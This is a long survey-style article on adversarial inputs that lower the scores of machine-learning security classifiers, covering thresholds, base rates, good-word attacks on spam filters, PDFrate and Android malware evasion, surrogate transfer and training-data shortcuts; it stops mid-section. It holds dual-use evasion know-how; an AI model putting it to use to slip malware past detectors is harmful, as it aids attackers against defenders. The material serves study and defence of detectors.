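# Adversarial inputs that lower the confidence of deep-learning security classifiers and cause misclassification

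## Security classifiers, their scores and their adversaries

A security classifier is a program that judges whether a file, message, web page or network connection is malicious. Developers collect examples labelled malicious or benign, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels, so nobody writes the rule by hand. Antivirus products, spam filters, phishing detectors and network monitors all use such classifiers. Many now rely on deep learning, where the adjustable numbers are the weights of a neural network with many layers. Learned classifiers are attractive because they can recognise malware that no analyst has yet catalogued, which a list of known signatures cannot do.

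An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained classifier err, without changing what the input really is. Altered malware still runs, and an altered phishing page still collects passwords, but the classifier's confidence can fall far enough for the product to let the input through or pass it to a human.

### From a file to a list of numbers

A classifier works on numbers, so other software must first convert the input into measurements, called features. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides features for 1.1 million Windows programs and shows those of one example file. The file is 33,334 bytes long, imports 41 functions from other code libraries, has no digital signature, and contains 170 runs of printable text, none of which includes a web address. Other features count how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. Because there is no limit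 to the number of possible function names, a fixed formula assigns each name to one of 1,024 slots. Every file, whatever its size, becomes a list of 2,351 numbers.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) lengthened the list to 2,568 numbers and added Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. Only 696 of the numbers apply to those three formats, and they are mostly counts of bytes and text patterns. Even with this limited description, a classifier trained on PDFs scored a random malicious PDF higher than a random benign one about 99% of the time.

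The measurements a classifier uses depend on its task. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) represents an Android app as a long list of yes-or-no entries, such as whether it makes a certain system call or can reach the internet. Very few entries are "yes" for any one app. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) lists words for spam, the characters of the address and properties of the server for phishing pages, and statistics such as the number of connection requests within a time window for network flows. Some detectors run a program in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) and record what it does. Others feed a file's raw bytes to a neural network instead of using hand-made measurements.

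Every input exists both as a real object, in what researchers call the problem space, and as the numbers computed from it, in the feature space. This distinction matters when judging attacks because it is easy to write down a list of numbers that no working program could produce. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that attacks yielding only such a list are usually hypothetical.

### Logit, score and threshold

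From the features the classifier computes a logit, an unbounded sum of evidence. In the simplest design each feature x has a weight w, positive if the feature points towards malware and negative if it points away, and b is a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A deep network passes the features through its intermediate layers before it takes this last sum. The sigmoid function, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, use in their worked example of a small network, then squeezes the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

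σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of 5 gives 0.993. Doubling the logit from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01 to the score, so two files that both score above 0.99 may carry very different amounts of evidence.

Some networks, such as Grosse and colleagues' Android classifier, have two outputs, one for benign and one for malicious. If x₀ and x₁ are the evidence for each, the malicious output is e^x₁ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁), and the two outputs add up to 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^x₁ gives the sigmoid of x₁ − x₀, so for a two-class detector this design is equivalent to a single sigmoid output.

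The score, or confidence, is the number a classifier assigns to its judgement that an input is malicious. It may not be an accurate probability, even though it looks like one. If the classifier is well calibrated, about nine in ten files with a score of 0.9 are malicious.

To act on a score, the product needs a threshold at or above which it treats an input as malicious. At a threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's baseline classifier (a set of decision trees, not a neural network) wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign files (its false-positive rate) and caught about 93% of the malware. At a false-positive rate just under 1%, it caught more than 98%.

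How strict a given threshold is depends on how the classifier's scores are distributed, so 0.5 has no special status. In *Don't Trust Us* (2026), an Android malware detector with its threshold fixed at 0.5 was right in 93.1% of its alarms but found only 65.7% of the malware.

Many systems add a review band, which sends cases with middling scores to a human or a second check. Widening the band sends more cases to review. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes a malware detector with a similar mechanism based on conflicting evidence rather than scores. It refers a case to people when the pieces of evidence conflict too much. At its most permissive setting, the detector missed 4.1% of malware that adapts to avoid detection. At its strictest, it missed 0.5% but referred 14.8% of cases to people, a share the paper calls prohibitive.

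The classifier is also only one part of a larger detection system. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, point out that some inputs never reach the learned model, for instance because they match a known signature and are handled separately. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a current design for a large company, mostly in simulation. New programs get a quick score, and only the suspicious ones go on to a sandbox. Separate software combines weak signals about the same person or device into alerts. A language model may then close some alerts, within limits that a fixed policy sets in advance, and analysts read the rest. Each of these handovers has its own threshold.

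### Why products tolerate so few false alarms

Most of what a security product inspects is harmless. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, cite a 2017 estimate that benign files on a network outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1. Because of this ratio, called the base rate, even a good classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

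The byte-reading network in *Bytes to Threats* (2026) has an accuracy of 98.35%. In its test, it missed 1.42% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.94% of the benign files, or 253 out of 13,022. Most of the test files were malware, and more than 98% of the alarms were correct. If the same network, with the same error rates, scanned 80,000 benign files and 1,000 malicious ones, the 80-to-1 ratio, it would raise about 986 correct alarms and 1,552 false ones, so about three in five alarms would be wrong.

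In general, if a fraction p of inputs is malicious, then

share of alarms that are correct = (detection rate × p) / (detection rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

and when p is small the false-positive rate dominates. Cut that rate to 0.1% and the 1,552 false alarms become 80. This is why Nguyen and colleagues put the acceptable rate for a deployed product at 0.1% at most and preferably 0.001% or less. It is also a reason to read headline results with care. The benchmark classifier of Joyce and colleagues detects 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, and they note themselves that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

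People have limited time to check alerts, so the acceptable false-positive rate depends on how many items the detector scans. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) shows this with a single detector of malicious software packages in two settings. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, it ran at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and produced 2.18 false alarms a day. For a company that used 584 packages, it ran at 10% and produced 1.24. In *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026), which concerns attackers who probe a company's directory of users and machines, the developers discarded any detection rule that averaged at least one false alarm a day for any relevant customer. They feared that analysts would tire of the alerts and stop trusting them. Canale allowed a whole simulated company ten false alarms a day and found that a set of simple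 signature rules caught 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640.

Setting the threshold is hard because the operator must choose it before seeing the files it will apply to. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies had either chosen the threshold using the test data, which an operator would not have, or had not reported how they chose it. When thresholds were chosen on separate validation data, some earlier detection rates turned out to be wrong by 35% or more. A lower target false-positive rate makes the threshold harder to estimate, because fewer benign files score near it.

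So security products run at high thresholds for good reasons. The cost is that an input can look rather suspicious and still pass.

### Evasion and poisoning

Attackers can make a classifier err in two main ways. Evasion changes a malicious input so that the classifier labels it benign, without changing the model. Poisoning corrupts the data the classifier learns from, so that the model itself is faulty. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, dates both to well before the deep-learning boom. Researchers demonstrated evasion against simple spam filters in 2004 and poisoning against a system that generated signatures for computer worms in 2006.

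Evasion and poisoning can overlap. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a detector that keeps learning after deployment. If an attack gets past it once, the detector may learn to treat that traffic as normal, making the next attempt harder to catch. They class this as evasion because the poisoning is usually a by-product and depends on the evasion working first.

Papernot and colleagues define the search for an adversarial input as finding the smallest alteration δ to an input X for which a classifier F gives F(X + δ) = Y*, where Y* is the output the attacker wants. For images, a small alteration is a proxy for one that a person would not notice. Security needs a different condition, so Grosse and colleagues required that the altered app keep its functions. As a precaution, they allowed only changes that add content without removing any.

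They also set aside the opposite error, a benign app labelled malicious, arguing that an honest author has no reason to want it. This argument is fair for apps but less so elsewhere. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues describe attackers who make malicious network sessions resemble ordinary traffic so that the system starts blocking legitimate users.

### What the attacker wants

Papernot and colleagues distinguish four attacker goals, in order of increasing difficulty. Their examples use a network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes.

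- Confidence reduction: the classifier becomes less sure, so that its answer is ambiguous.
- Misclassification: the answer changes to any class other than the original one.
- Targeted misclassification: the attacker produces an input that gets one chosen answer. It need not start from anything meaningful; a set of speckles that the network reads as a digit will do.
- Source/target misclassification: a particular input gets a particular wrong answer, as when a few added speckles turn one digit into another in the network's reading.

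With ten classes, causing any wrong label and causing a specific wrong label are different tasks. They are the same task for a malware detector with two classes, because the only wrong label for a malicious file is "benign". Rosenberg and colleagues make the more general point that in a two-class detector, lowering the probability of the current class is the same as raising the probability of the other.

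A high threshold nearly removes the difference between the first two goals, reducing confidence and causing misclassification. The digit reader chooses the class with the highest score, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 doesn't change its answer. In a malware detector with the 2018 threshold of 0.871, the same fall means the file is classified as benign, even though its score for "malicious" is still four times its score for "benign".

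The logit shows how much easier the second task has become. Inverting the sigmoid gives z = ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score s. A file that scores 0.99 has a logit of about 4.6. To get below a threshold of 0.5 it must lose all of that. To get below 0.871, where the logit is about 1.9, it must lose 2.7. The same strictness that spares analysts from false alarms shortens the distance an attacker has to cover. (This is arithmetic about evidence, for a detector whose score comes from a sigmoid. How much work it takes to remove a unit of evidence from a real file differs from one classifier to the next.)

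Lowering a classifier's confidence does not always cause misclassification. If the score stays above the threshold, the product acts as it would have anyway. If the product has a review band, a score that falls into it sends the input to a human analyst instead of letting it through. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial phishing-page detector that works this way. According to a summary by Vassilev and colleagues, 100 of the 4,600 pages that the detector had marked uncertain and sent to analysts were adversarial. Attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping or blurring images. These pages had not evaded detection outright, but analysts had to spend time on each one and judge it correctly.

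### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can find out. Papernot and colleagues rank five levels of knowledge, all for attacks on a model that has finished training. Later writers mostly use a coarser scale of white-box (full knowledge of the attacked model), gray-box (partial knowledge) and black-box (minimal knowledge). The table compares the two scales, following the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues.

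| Level | What the attacker has | Coarser term |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The training set, the training method, the network's design and its learned weights | White-box |
| Architecture | The design and the learned weights, without the training set | Gray-box |
| Training data | Data of the same kind as the training set, without the design | Gray-box |
| Oracle | The ability to submit inputs and see the outputs | Black-box |
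| Samples | A collection of inputs with their outputs, and no way to try new ones | Black-box |

The coarser terms are used inconsistently. Rosenberg and colleagues would call the second level white-box, since they require only knowledge of the architecture. They also class an attacker who sees scores as well as labels as gray-box, while Vassilev and colleagues call the same attacker black-box. An attacker who sees scores can tell whether a change affected the classifier's output even when it didn't cross the threshold and change the label. Two "black-box" successes reported in different papers may therefore have relied on quite different information.

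An attacker with limited knowledge of a detector can still train a surrogate model to stand in for it, using similar data or queries to the detector. Adversarial inputs made for the surrogate often work on the original too, an effect called transfer.

Rosenberg and colleagues think white-box knowledge is rarely available in practice, though an insider might supply it. Vassilev and colleagues still defend studying it as a worst-case test. Apruzzese and colleagues are more sceptical. In what they call invisible systems, such as Facebook's defences against spam, an outsider may not learn that a classifier judged the input, or may see some consequence only after a long and unpredictable delay. This puts the attacker below even the fifth level. Apruzzese and colleagues also object that all the box terms describe knowledge of the model, when the attacker faces the whole system around it. Both objections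 seem right, and they affect how far laboratory success rates apply to deployed products, though the underlying weakness remains.

### Where the weaknesses come from

Classifiers are vulnerable to altered inputs because of how people built them. The weaknesses come from the training data, the architecture (how the model takes in an input and combines the input's parts), and the development process, which includes the choice of thresholds and tests. The following sections cover them in that order. This grouping is only a way to organize the material, and the published schemes of NIST and the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, group weaknesses differently.

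A single failure can have several causes. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) sorts common research mistakes by the stage of work at which they arise. One example is a network intrusion detector trained on attacks that came mostly from one region of the network, which may learn to recognise a range of addresses rather than the attacks themselves. The paper classifies this mistake under system design but lists unrepresentative data as a frequent cause. The designers could have prevented it by withholding the addresses from the detector, and a test set drawn from the same traffic would not have revealed it.

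## How a changed input lowers a classifier's score

A linear detector is the easiest to follow. It adds its weighted features and a constant bias, b, to get a logit, then applies the sigmoid to turn the logit into a score. Suppose a malicious file's features contribute 4.0 and b is −1.5. The logit is 2.5 and the score is 0.924. An attacker then adds content of a kind found mostly in benign training files, and each added feature contributes −0.5.

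| Benign features added | Logit | Score | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.924 | malicious | malicious |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.881 | benign | malicious |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.731 | benign | malicious |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.500 | benign | malicious |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.378 | benign | benign |

One addition gets the file past a product that blocks at 0.90. A product that blocks at 0.50 still catches the file after five additions, because a score exactly at the threshold counts as malicious, but misses it after six. The first five additions therefore make the classifier less confident without changing its answer. If a product blocked at 0.90 and sent files scoring from 0.50 up to 0.90 to an analyst, malware with one to five additions would take up some of the analyst's time, and malware with six would get through.

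Every row includes the 4.0 of malicious evidence. The total falls only because benign evidence can cancel malicious evidence in a sum. Some other ways of pooling evidence do not allow this.

### Good words in spam

Researchers first studied this kind of failure in spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the first adversarial inputs against linear spam filters to 2004 and 2005, about ten years before similar failures in image-recognition networks made the subject famous.

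Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, studied naive Bayes, then the standard method for filtering spam. It compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

This sum has the same form as the earlier one. The first term on the right is the bias, and each word adds its own evidence. A word five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam contributes ln(1/5), or about −1.6. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class, so ten such words contribute about −16 even if they usually appear together.

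Dalvi and colleagues modeled a spammer who incurs a penalty for every change to a message. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that brings the message's log-odds of being spam down to the threshold. If that total exceeds the value of a delivered message, the spammer leaves the message unchanged. On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any changes. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

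This spammer knew every parameter of the filter, which real spammers do not. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other a maximum-entropy model, which is the sigmoid of a weighted sum. They then counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

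An attacker with no access to the filter could compare public English text with public spam and add words typical of the former. Evading the naive Bayes filter took about 112 such words, and evading the maximum entropy filter took about 149. Those figures are for the best of four word lists. The best list for one filter was the worst for the other, so an attacker who had to guess which list to use might have needed several times as many words. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already padded so many messages with them that the filters counted such words as signs of spam.

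An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy. Finding those words took about 62,000 test messages for naive Bayes and 69,000 for maximum entropy.

On ordinary mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes, but it gave a few words very large weights. Its most negative weight could supply 63% of the score reduction that the median blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Accuracy on unmodified inputs is therefore a poor guide to resistance to attack. Both filters ran at a false-positive rate of 10%, far higher than security products allow. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, the filters became more vulnerable, as one would expect if a stricter threshold leaves less evidence to cancel.

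### PDFrate

Both spam filters were linear, but PDFrate, an online service that rated PDF files, used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree voted based on some of a file's 202 features. A small change in a feature usually changed no votes, so an attacker could not follow a smooth gradient to lower the score.

In the early 2010s, Šrndić and Laskov's *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* tested 100 malicious PDFs, 97 of which the classifier PDFrate had scored at 100%. Šrndić and Laskov added content that PDF viewers ignore but that changes the features PDFrate measures. They could alter only about a third of the features. A separate analysis service confirmed that the changed files were still malicious. The scores fell from almost 100% to a median of about 33%, even when the attacker knew some of the features but not the training data or the type of classifier. Across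 six versions of the experiment, the median ranged from 28% to 42%.

At a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed as benign in five of the six versions. An operator could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but against the best-informed attacker this raised the false-positive rate to about 7%, which is too high for any product.

PDFrate's training data also included all 100 original files, correctly labeled. Extra knowledge helped the attacker surprisingly little. The best-informed attack beat the better of the two least-informed ones by only about six percentage points.

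### Sensitivity in a deep network

In a linear detector, each feature has one weight, which determines the effect of changing that feature. In a deep network, the effect also depends on the values of the other features, so an attacker needs the gradient instead. The gradient lists, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases slightly from its current value. The gradient of a linear detector's logit is its list of weights, but a deep network's gradient varies between inputs and can change after every alteration.

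To train a network, developers compute gradients, which measure how the error changes with each weight, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. An attacker holds the weights fixed and measures how the output changes with each feature of the input. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, presented a gradient-based method of this kind for security classifiers.

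It matters where one measures. If s is the score and z the logit, then

∂s/∂xᵢ = s(1 − s) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the score s is 0.5, 0.07 when s is 0.924 and 0.001 when s is 0.999. A very confident score therefore looks insensitive to every feature, even when the evidence for it would be easy to cancel. Papernot and colleagues found a related problem in a ten-class network, where the conversion to probabilities distorted the gradients, so they measured sensitivity one layer earlier.

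With gradients in hand, the attacker faces the spammer's budget problem again:

minimise cost(δ), subject to s(x + δ) < t and x + δ being an input that someone could really produce

Here t is the threshold and δ, as before, is the change to the input x. For images, the cost might be the number of altered pixels or the largest change to any one pixel. Dalvi and colleagues could solve their version of the problem to any desired precision because their classifier added up the evidence. A deep network's output has many dips and ridges, so a search that always moves downhill may stop in a dip that is not the lowest.

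Attack methods therefore use approximations. The fast gradient sign method, which Grosse and colleagues credit to Goodfellow, treats the network as linear near the input and changes every feature a little in a single step. Papernot and colleagues instead change a few features as much as possible, recomputing the gradient along the way. Either search can miss a smaller change that would work, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the classifier is safe.

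### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose an attacker may change each feature of a linear detector by at most e, up or down. To lower the logit as far as possible, the attacker reduces every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. All the effects then point the same way:

change in logit = −e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An EMBER list has 2,351 features. If each has a weight of size 0.1 and e is 0.01, each feature moves the logit by only 0.001, but together they move it by 2.35. This lowers the logit in the worked example from 2.5 to 0.15, and the score from 0.924 to about 0.54. With only 20 features, the same change per feature would move the logit by 0.02.

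The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of features, to about 0.05 here, so a developer who tested this detector with random noise would find it very stable.

The argument applies to deep networks to the extent that they behave linearly over short distances, as many do because their layers are largely weighted sums. It applies less well to security features. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't. When features are yes or no, an attacker flips a few of them, so a handful of large weights matters more than thousands of small ones.

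### Early results on digits and Android apps

Papernot and colleagues tested their method in 2015 on LeNet, a network that reads handwritten digits. They took 30,000 images and tried to make the network misread each one as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attacker knew the network's design and weights and could raise up to 14.5% of an image's pixels to full intensity. The network gave the attacker's chosen answer in 97.10% of cases. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. The average was 4.44% when failed attempts, which used the whole allowance, were included.

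People were much harder to fool than the network. In an online study, participants named the right digit about 90% of the time when less than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% for unaltered images. Digits that the network initially recognised with the most confidence tended to need more altered pixels before its classification changed.

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to Android malware in 2016. Their dataset contained 129,013 apps and 545,333 possible yes-or-no features. They allowed at most 20 additions per app, all in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. The average malicious app had 62 features before these additions.

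Between 35% and 84% of the malware that a network had previously caught passed as benign, depending on the network's size and the share of malware in its training batches. The average number of additions ranged from about 10 to 18. The networks chose whichever class scored higher, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

A deep network thus failed in much the same way as a spam filter. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces the similarity to the first layer of a network like Grosse's, which looks up a list of learned numbers for each feature present and adds the lists together. Adding benign features can cancel malicious evidence in this layer, before it reaches the deeper ones. The deeper layers make the effect of an added feature harder to predict by hand, but the gradient predicts it.

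### What an attacker learns from a score

If the detector in the table blocks at 0.50, an attacker who sees only labels may add benign features one at a time, get the answer "malicious" five times, and still not know whether the additions are helping. An attacker who sees scores learns after one try that the score fell from 0.924 to 0.881. Inverting the sigmoid gives logits of 2.5 and 2.0, so the attacker knows that the added feature's weight is exactly −0.5. In a deep network, this figure would hold only near that input, but the attacker could still use it to choose changes that lower the score.

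Rounding hides some of the drop in score. If a service reports scores to two decimal places, every logit above about 5.3 appears as 1.00, so an attacker starting from a very confident verdict sees no change until much of the evidence for that verdict is gone.

A label is informative only when the input is close enough to the threshold that the label might change. Lowd and Meek's test messages worked because they started from a pair of messages that differed by one word and fell on opposite sides of the threshold, where a single good word could change the label.

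In theory, an attacker who sees only the labels from a linear classifier can find a nearly minimal change that evades it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that if the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest such change, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the features are yes-or-no and changes to them count equally, the attacker can find an evasion that changes at most twice as many features as necessary. This holds even though finding out whether a given yes-or-no feature ever affects the label is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The attacker needs to find only one small change that works, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole classifier. The proofs assume that the attacker can submit any combination of features, which is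 hard to arrange with real files.

Withholding scores forces an attacker to send more queries, and whether that number is practical depends on the target. In their spam-filter paper, Lowd and Meek estimated that 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for a spammer hoping to deliver ten million, while even 10,000 might be too many against a filter guarding 1,000 accounts. Label-only attacks can now be effective. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained their attack on a surrogate and then evaded Android detectors in 78.8% of attempts on average, using only labels from the target.

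Even an attacker with minimal knowledge has to know roughly what the classifier measures. Biggio and Roli give the example of a detector that analyzes programs as they run. Adding code that never executes doesn't change its score, no matter how many queries the attacker makes.

### Why adversarial inputs transfer

Šrndić and Laskov altered the files offline and submitted only the finished versions to PDFrate, so their attacks did not rely on its output. PDFrate uses a random forest, which has no usable gradient, so for some of the attacks they trained a support vector machine as a substitute and followed its gradient. They expected this to work because many learning methods rely on the same statistical properties of the data. If a certain kind of content is common in benign PDFs, almost any method trained on PDFs will treat it as evidence that a file is benign.

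The linear case shows how good the match has to be. Let w be the target's weights and v the surrogate's. An attacker who follows the surrogate changes each feature by e according to the sign of v, and the target's logit changes by

−e × (w₁·sign(v₁) + w₂·sign(v₂) + … + wₙ·sign(vₙ))

The attacker's change to a feature lowers the target's score if the feature's weight has the same sign in the surrogate and the target, and raises it if the signs differ. If all weights are the same size and the signs match for 80% of the features, the attack keeps 60% of its full effect. In the example with 2,351 features, the logit would fall by 1.41 instead of 2.35, and the score would end up near 0.75, which is still above 0.50 but well below a blocking threshold of 0.90. A surrogate doesn't have to reproduce the target's scores, or even be a good classifier, as long as most of its weights have the same sign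 as the target's.

The attack made the support vector machine score every file as strongly benign, but the same files kept median scores of 29% to 34% on PDFrate, so only part of the effect carried over. The attack still worked when it was built on a surrogate that classified only 61% of PDFrate's own training data correctly. That surrogate was trained on data the attacker could have gathered independently.

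In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) report that inputs altered to fool a small neural network also fooled a random forest that classified Windows programs. The forest misclassified up to 52.9% of the altered inputs. Changing all features in one step fooled the forest more often than refining the change over ten steps, which peaked at 45.2%. The researchers attribute this to the longer search fitting quirks of the neural network that the forest lacks.

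This is weak evidence about real malware because the experiment altered lists of 30 summary numbers and produced no files. The error rate also appears to include mistakes that the forest made anyway, since it was wrong on 11.8% of untouched inputs, and about half of the inputs were benign. The explanation is also doubtful, because the text describes success against the surrogate as rising with the size of the change, but the published ratios imply that it stayed at about 66%.

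### Competing explanations

The mechanics above explain how a score falls, but researchers still disagree about why training produces classifiers that fail so easily. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that the field has no consensus on the fundamental mechanism.

One explanation is that networks are too linear. They behave so much like weighted sums that small input changes add up. This explains well why one-step attacks work and why random noise doesn't reveal the problem. But it can't be the full explanation, because PDFrate's decision trees were not linear and their scores also collapsed. Linearity also doesn't explain which features end up with large weights. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly argues that linearity makes gradient attacks on networks possible, but that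 the vulnerability depends on which directions are sensitive.

Papernot and colleagues also attribute adversarial inputs to limited data. A network trained on a finite set of examples generalises imperfectly, and adversarial inputs fall where it generalises badly. This is plausible for the Android detector, which had more than four times as many possible features as there were apps in the data. However, inputs seen in training were not safer starting points, which counts against the simplest form of the explanation. The digit attack succeeded on 97.05% of attempts whether it started from training or test images, and PDFrate had trained on the original versions of the files that later got past it. The altered versions were new to both classifiers, so limited data could still explain the attacks if the training sets lacked examples close to those versions, even if they contained the originals.

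Another explanation is that training only for accuracy rewards a classifier for using patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but are easy to disturb. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the influential version of this account to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, who worked on images, but good words in spam are also a clear example. These words occur more often in legitimate mail, so using them makes a filter more accurate until spammers add them to their messages. The account also explains why the more accurate of Lowd and Meek's filters could be easier to fool, and why attacks transfer, since different models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns.

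Gorton and Lewis propose superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In small artificial networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a standard image network, they tested only whether adversarial training affected superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* connects this effect to fragile features. On synthetic data where the fragile features were known in advance, adversarial training made the network drop exactly those features, which left it fewer to represent.

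Superposition can't be necessary for the failures described here, though it may explain a good deal about deep networks. A linear spam filter keeps a separate weight for every word and has no hidden layer where features could overlap, yet adding twenty words still defeated it. For security classifiers, the fragile-feature account fits the evidence best. On that account, much of the cause lies in the training data, which determine which patterns look predictive.

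## Weaknesses that come from the training data

What a classifier learns from its training examples is useful later only if later inputs resemble them. Researchers usually state the requirement as an assumption that training examples and future inputs are independent draws from one distribution:

P(x, y) in training = P(x, y) in use

Here x is the list of features and y is the true label. If the assumption holds, a classifier that misclassifies 2% of a large set of unseen examples will misclassify about 2% of its inputs after deployment.

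Over time, incoming data stop following the distribution of the training data, even if nobody attacks the classifier. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem concept drift. The share of malware among the inputs can change, new malware families can appear, and old warning signs can stop indicating malware. For example, packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs, was long associated mainly with malware, but legitimate companies now use it to protect their software.

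An adversary breaks the assumption that inputs are drawn at random by choosing inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier errs on one in a million random inputs. Its measured accuracy will be very high, but an attacker who finds one of the misclassified inputs can send it repeatedly, and the classifier will be wrong every time. Testing on random inputs does not measure how hard such an input is to find.

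### Features outside the vocabulary

Many Android detectors use yes-or-no features that record whether an app contains each string on a fixed list, such as permissions, function names and web addresses. Developers build this list, called the vocabulary, from the training data. The input omits any string that isn't on the list, so the detector can't distinguish two apps that differ only in such strings.

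Herzog and colleagues measured this blind spot on 224,965 apps from Google Play, using 2021 as the training year and July 2022 to December 2024 as the test period. Of the distinct strings in the test period, 85% did not appear in the training year. A vocabulary of 10,000 strings, a common size in this research, covered a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% in the test period.

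The 85% figure overstates the problem because it counts every distinct string once, however rare, and developers can invent component names and web addresses freely. The 28% figure is more informative. Even in the training year, when no string was new, the detector could not recognize most of the strings in a typical app, and its coverage fell by only one percentage point over time.

Whether the missing strings matter depends on what the detector could do with them. Kan and colleagues cut more than two million features to 10,000 and found that performance over the following four years stayed much the same, since their linear detector gave weight to only a small number of features anyway. Herzog and colleagues instead used a general text encoder, a model that turns any string into a list of numbers, so that a new string can resemble ones the detector already knows. They report results as F1,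 which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of malware detected):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When 10% of apps are malware, a detector that flags every app has an F1 of 0.18. An intermediate version of the team's MalSets design, which used the text encoder but read only the 10,000 strings, had an F1 of 0.429. When the same detector read every string, its F1 rose to 0.481.

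A detector that reads more strings also gives an attacker more possible changes to make. The simulated attackers in these experiments added pieces of benign code to malware, with 3,143 distinct changes available against the fixed vocabulary and 7,694 against the open one. Four of the five attacks still succeeded less often against the open vocabulary, although the strongest attack's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 96.5%.

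Training data can also lack whole kinds of attack, or have too few examples of them. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) notes that variants from malware families with few known samples are harder to detect, and every new campaign starts out as a small family. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case in a public dataset of network attacks. The quarter of the data set aside for testing contained 680,000 examples of one flooding attack but as few as three of Heartbleed, an attack that makes a vulnerable server leak the contents of its memory.

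A classifier trained on the rest of this dataset recognised Heartbleed with an F1 of 1.0. It recognised none of the 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that Jacobs and colleagues then generated with the tool that the dataset's creators had used. The only difference was that the new attacks closed the connection after the server's reply, whereas all the recorded ones had left it open.

### Shortcuts in packed programs

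The Heartbleed classifier had learned a side effect of how the attack was recorded. Researchers call this a shortcut. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) defines shortcuts as a model's reliance on spurious correlations between inputs and labels instead of meaningful features. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal shortcuts because they work just as well on test examples from the same dataset.

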